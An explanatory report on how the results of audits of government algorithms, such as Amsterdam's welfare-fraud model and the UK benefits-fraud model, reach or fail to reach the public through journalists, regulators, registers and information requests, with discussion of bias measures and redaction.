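Audit findings usually reach the public through a news story, a regulator's report, a public register of algorithms or a freedom-of-information request. On each of these routes, someone other than the auditor usually helps decide what to leave out. For several reasons, including redactions by AI companies, readers may learn less than the auditor did.

| Route | Who writes what the public reads | Who decides what to leave out |
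|---|---|---|
| Press investigation | Journalists | The journalists, and whoever controls the data they need |
| Regulator's report | The regulator | The regulator |
| Public register | The organisation that uses the algorithm | The same organisation |
| Information request | The organisation, in documents it wrote for its own use | The organisation, subject to appeal |

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

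Amsterdam spent years building Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for further investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more faulty applications among those it did investigate, and treat groups equally. The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, none of which stated gender or ethnic background. If it flagged an application, an investigator could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

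In early 2023 Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, asked Amsterdam for its code, documents and data. Its reporters had fought for over a year to get similar material elsewhere, but Amsterdam complied at once. MIT Technology Review, one of Lighthouse's partners, reports that the city disclosed several versions of the model. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so the journalists designed their own tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. The journalists published their findings in 2025.

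The city measured bias by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It tested the first model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants, and then used a corrected model on live applications.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| First model | Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one |
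| Corrected model, before the pilot | Western and non-Western nationals were almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged |
| Corrected model, in the pilot of June to August 2023 | Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men |

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those of Western nationals and less to those of non-Western nationals. It did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. This removed most of the gap between nationalities but widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else.

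The pilot also failed on the city's other aims. Investigations increased, and investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old procedure. Lighthouse suspects the city set the threshold for flagging too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the reversed bias. In November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the model.

Because Lighthouse obtained the underlying counts, it could also show what the city's choice of measure left out. These are its figures for one test of the first model, in per cent:

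| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6 | 53.0 |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7 | 17.7 |
| Wrongly flagged, among those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9 | 43.9 |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6 | 33.3 |

The first three rows suggest that the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests the opposite. ProPublica and the makers of COMPAS were divided by the same conflict between measures. The city chose its measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. If it had published only that measure, the public would not have seen that the results conflicted.

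The percentages do not describe ordinary applicants, either. They imply that 47% of Dutch applications and 60% of non-Dutch applications deserved investigation, but caseworkers had normally flagged only about 7% of people.

Lighthouse acknowledges that the city could have returned false figures under this arrangement, but Lighthouse saw no sign of this, and the results broadly matched the city's internal reports. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly. Even so, Amsterdam was far more open than the other governments Lighthouse had investigated. Rotterdam said it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

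### The British benefits model

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main welfare benefit, can ask for an advance to cover their bills until the first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score these requests for fraud risk. Staff review the high-risk ones and decide whether to pay.

In February 2024 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) carried out an internal "fairness analysis" of its AI fraud detection system. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through an information request. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, officials found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but had "no immediate concerns" about unfair treatment. They did not analyse race or sex.

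The department blacked out the details readers needed to judge this conclusion. The public could not see which age groups the model was more likely to flag wrongly, how it treated different nationalities, or whether disabled people did better or worse than others. Officials said they wanted to stop people from gaming the system.

After criticism from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) promised to publish its analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The result was DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment with the kind of breakdown officials had previously withheld. It covers April 2024 to March 2025, so it does not supply the figures missing from the earlier analysis. The assessment counts a referral as correct if a member of staff then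 refused the payment.

| Group | Compared with | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

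The department considered a result good if both figures pointed the same way, because a group with more fraud should have more referrals. It accepted that the results for older people and non-UK nationals did not fit this pattern and said it would retrain the model. It still concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination, partly because staff make every decision and a referral typically delays a legitimate request by only one day.

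The results are less reassuring by Amsterdam's measure. Non-UK nationals had their requests referred at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals, and their referrals were no more likely to be correct than those of UK nationals. Non-UK nationals were therefore more than twice as likely to have a legitimate request referred.

The department counted the result for couples as good, but readers cannot check this because the assessment gives ratios without the underlying rates. Suppose the model refers 2% of single people's requests. If 30% of those referrals are correct, couples are wrongly referred more often than single people (1.54% of requests compared with 1.40%). If only 10% are correct, couples are wrongly referred less often (1.62% compared with 1.80%). Publishing the share of single people's referrals that are correct would show which group is wrongly referred more often.

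More has come out since then, partly through Parliament. In September 2026, the committee published DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), about the model's effectiveness, eight weeks after the letter was dated. The department is testing another model, which selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

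### How well do information requests work?

The Public Law Project's success was unusual. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, examined 51 requests to the department about automated fraud detection, made since 2018 through the website WhatDoTheyKnow. The department answered seven in full and 24 in part. In four cases it released documents only after the person complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which rules on such disputes. Others who had asked for the same documents but had not complained did not get them. Disclosure therefore depended partly on whether the person asking knew the appeals procedure and had time to use it.

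An appeal can take years. In April 2022 Jake Hurfurt, of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, asked for the department's data protection impact assessments, which describe the risks of using people's data and the steps taken to reduce them. He received redacted copies in February 2023 and appealed for the rest. The First-tier Tribunal rejected the appeal in March 2026, nearly four years after his request (*Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor*). But the department had released more material during the hearing, including risk scores.

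Cost can also block a request. Solicitors Journal's *Lotz v Information Commissioner* describes a 2026 ruling on the algorithm that set the order in which people moved to Universal Credit from older benefits. The tribunal found that the department did hold more information about the algorithm, but that retrieving it would exceed the legal cost limit.

Public bodies can also disclose less over time. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, Big Brother Watch complains that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions now withholds details it once released, and has treated even the names of programming languages as too sensitive to publish.

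### Public registers

Government bodies describe their algorithms in a public online register, so people don't have to request the information. Entries follow standard headings, such as what the system does, which data it uses and who checks its decisions. The body that uses the system writes the entry itself, as with Canada's published impact assessments.

The British register has had an entry for the benefits model since December 2025. In DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, 17 fields read "Withheld under FOI Act", including the model's name, version and design, and how often the department uses it. The title of the page is nonetheless the model's name or something close to it. The entry is a useful starting point because it links to the fairness assessment and explains how staff review the model's referrals, but an outsider could not use it to check the model.

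The Smart Check entry in the Dutch government's register does not reflect the results of the pilot. In it, the City of Amsterdam lists its bias analysis among the pilot's advantages and promises to decide afterwards whether the new method is better for residents. This fairly described the city's tests at the time, but the pilot then produced new biases, so the entry would have misled anyone who relied on it. Register entries should carry a date and be updated when a later test changes the result.

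### The Information Commissioner's recruitment audits

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited several companies that develop or supply AI recruitment tools, with their agreement. It announced the audits in November 2024 (ICO, 2024). Auditors read policies and design documents and interviewed staff, and each company received its own report. The ICO published a single public summary, *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), which refers to companies by labels such as "Organisation A".

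The auditors made 296 recommendations. The companies accepted 97% of them in full and 3% in part, and rejected none. (The executive summary rounds this up, stating that companies accepted all of them.)

The ICO found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with particular protected characteristics. Others guessed people's gender or ethnicity, often from their names, and the ICO considered these guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias. One supplier had launched its tool without a planned accuracy test and relied on the tool being "at least better than random".

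The ICO's summary does not link any fault to a product, so an employer cannot tell from it whether it bought a tool with one of the faults, and a rejected applicant cannot use it to challenge a decision. The summary gives general advice instead, and the ICO also published questions for employers to ask suppliers, which helps careful buyers.

The argument for anonymity is that it makes companies more willing to open their files. The high acceptance rate fits this argument, though companies might have accepted the same recommendations if the ICO had named them. A company that accepts a recommendation has also only promised to act on it. The ICO went back to some companies with significant outstanding risks and confirmed that they had begun work on the changes, but outsiders cannot tell what any one company did. Without names, the public could not put pressure on individual companies as it did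 after Gender Shades.

### Audits that stay unpublished

The number of unpublished audits is unknown, but some auditors have disclosed their own. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) report that the audit organisation Eticas audited two national systems in Latin America, and that the commissioning institutions never released either audit. One system estimates the risk to 3.9 million children, and the other matches job seekers with vacancies. Eticas delivered the child-welfare audit in March 2020. Six years later, it could describe the findings but not name the country, and it did not know whether officials had adopted any of its recommendations.

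In July 2026 Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than 20 published external audits and assessments of systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia over the past decade. Between 10 and 15 met the strictest definition. Researchers have identified 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

The count may miss audits that appeared only in local languages or on obscure websites. Eticas also has an interest in the result, since it sells audits and wants funders to require more of them. But the true number of audits would have to be many times higher than the count to change the conclusion that most of these systems have no published audit.

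Secrecy is only one reason that audit findings do not reach the public. In many cases nobody pays for an audit, and in others the auditors cannot get access to the system. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana, but the authorities refused it access, so it published its method and its findings on human rights instead. Occasionally a court orders an examination. In 2022, court-ordered examinations of a face recognition system in Buenos Aires showed that officials had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives, although the law restricted searches to that list.

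Eticas's experience also shows that publication depends heavily on who commissions an audit. The Inter-American Development Bank published Eticas's audit of Robot Laura, which predicts when Brazilian hospital patients will deteriorate. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its warnings were correct for 67.9% of the men it flagged but only 39.3% of the women. Eticas had found more alarming problems in the child-welfare system, but the public heard nothing about them for years.

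### What a reader needs from an audit report

A reader without technical training needs to know what question the auditor asked, which version of the system the auditor tested, what the auditor could not check, the findings in plain numbers, and who will fix any problems.

In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry into the benefits model. It reported in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that officials had shown it classified material, and that it was satisfied the model did not use nationality as a risk factor. According to the department's own figures, foreigners were more than twice as likely to face a check as British claimants. Both statements can be true, because other information about a claim can correlate with nationality, as it did in Amsterdam,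 but many readers would take the IMA's finding to mean that foreigners were no more likely to be checked.

Readers of an audit need to know which version of the system it tested. Amsterdam's three sets of results would be confusing if readers could not tell the first model from the corrected one. In Britain, the department has promised to retrain its model but withholds the version number, so readers of the register cannot tell whether the 2025 assessment still applies.

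Age was the only legally protected characteristic covered in that assessment, because too few of the people whom the model flagged had answered the department's optional questions about the others. The assessment includes a warning about this, without which readers might assume that race was not a problem because it was not mentioned. The audit of Robot Laura was also limited, as it used 2,874 records from one hospital although the system had operated in 40 centres.

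The developers of the Latin American child-welfare model reported a score of 0.94. This means that, given one child who later enters a programme that separates children from their families and one who does not, the model gives the first child the higher risk score 94% of the time. A caseworker could easily misread the figure as "94% accurate". At the threshold that triggers alerts, the model detected 73% of the children who were later separated.

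Such separations affect about three in every 1,000 children, or about 300 in 100,000. The model suggests alerts for the 5% of children with the highest scores, so it would flag 5,000 of those 100,000. The flagged group would include about 220 of the 300 children who were later separated, and the model would miss about 80. A caseworker can use these numbers to decide how far to trust an alert or the absence of one.

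The British assessment has a similar problem. The department describes its model as about three times as effective as a random sample, and says it made the sample by combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample were high-risk requests, its fraud rate would be at least half that of the high-risk group, so the model could be at most twice as effective. The department presumably means that it took the same fraction of each group. Giving the two fraud rates would have been clearer.

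Readers of an audit should be able to see who will carry out each remedy and by when. Eticas recommended that hospitals warn staff that Robot Laura underestimated the risk to women aged 18 to 39, which a ward manager could act on the same day. The DWP promised to retrain its model but gave no date.

### Whether the people affected can find and use audits

One study tested whether job seekers could find New York employers' bias audits by having students look for them, and the students rarely found them. Currie and Spring studied a more determined group, people who made information requests, and most of them still did not get everything they asked for. Neither study tested whether claimants or applicants understood an audit or used one to contest a decision.

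Few benefit claimants could probably do so. A person has to know that an algorithm was involved before looking for an audit of it, and the DWP does not tell its staff which referrals came from the model. It has a good reason, since staff who knew might simply agree with the model, but this also means that the employee handling a claim cannot tell the claimant whether the model flagged it. Big Brother Watch quotes a man who said the lack of explanation had added to the strain when officials reviewed his Universal Credit claim under a different scheme.

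Journalists, charities and lawyers may be the main readers of most audits, and may use them on other people's behalf. A plain summary would help them too, but they also need the tables and the method, so publishing only the summary would not be enough.

### How much should be published?

The most serious argument for withholding findings is the DWP's claim to the tribunal that organised criminals could combine small disclosures to work out its defences against fraud. The tribunal accepted that this risk was real, but nothing in the two fraud cases it saw suggested that the criminals had used knowledge of how the department processed data. It also noted that most of the redacted text had little to do with bias or AI.

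This argument is strong for the model's inputs and thresholds, because a fraudster who knew them could adjust a false claim, but weaker for the model's results. Knowing that the model refers people aged 55 to 65 more often might help someone invent a less suspicious age, but the department has since published that fact. It evidently considered the risk tolerable, which makes it harder to justify blacking out the same kind of information in the earlier analysis.

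Privacy is a good reason to withhold individual records, but totals rarely identify anyone unless the groups are very small. Amsterdam kept individual records private by running the journalists' tests on its own computers. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions could do the same without revealing how its model works. Amsterdam's experience is less useful as evidence about whether openness helps people commit fraud, because the city shelved the model and applicants had little time to exploit what they might have learned.

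The department also argued that officials would write less candid assessments if they expected to publish them. People probably write more cautiously for the public, but the tribunal replied that it would be wrong for officials to tailor such documents to avoid accountability. Publishing a separate account of the results would let officials write frankly in their working papers.

A trusted body can inspect secret material on the public's behalf, as the IMA did. This is better than no outside check, especially for security details, but readers cannot see whether the inspector asked the right question. The IMA's published reasons do not explain why non-UK nationals face more referrals. The IMA also drew some of its reassurance from the fairness assessment and the register entry, which the department had written.

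Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to make publication a condition of the audit contract, before anyone knows the result. They point to medicine, where journals have required researchers to register trials in advance since 2005. Among large, publicly funded trials of treatments for heart disease, the share reporting a benefit fell from 57% before registration became compulsory to 8% afterwards. Other changes in research may have contributed, but such a large fall suggests that researchers had been choosing which results to report. Organisations that commission audits can likewise release only the favourable ones.

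Such a contract could still give the organisation a fixed period to repair a security flaw before publication. It could also let the organisation withhold inputs that would help fraudsters, and require it to state what it had removed and why. Some companies would refuse an audit on these terms, which is a drawback where audits are voluntary, as the ICO's were. A government department that uses an algorithm to decide whose benefits to check has a weaker case for refusing, because the people it checks cannot switch to another provider.
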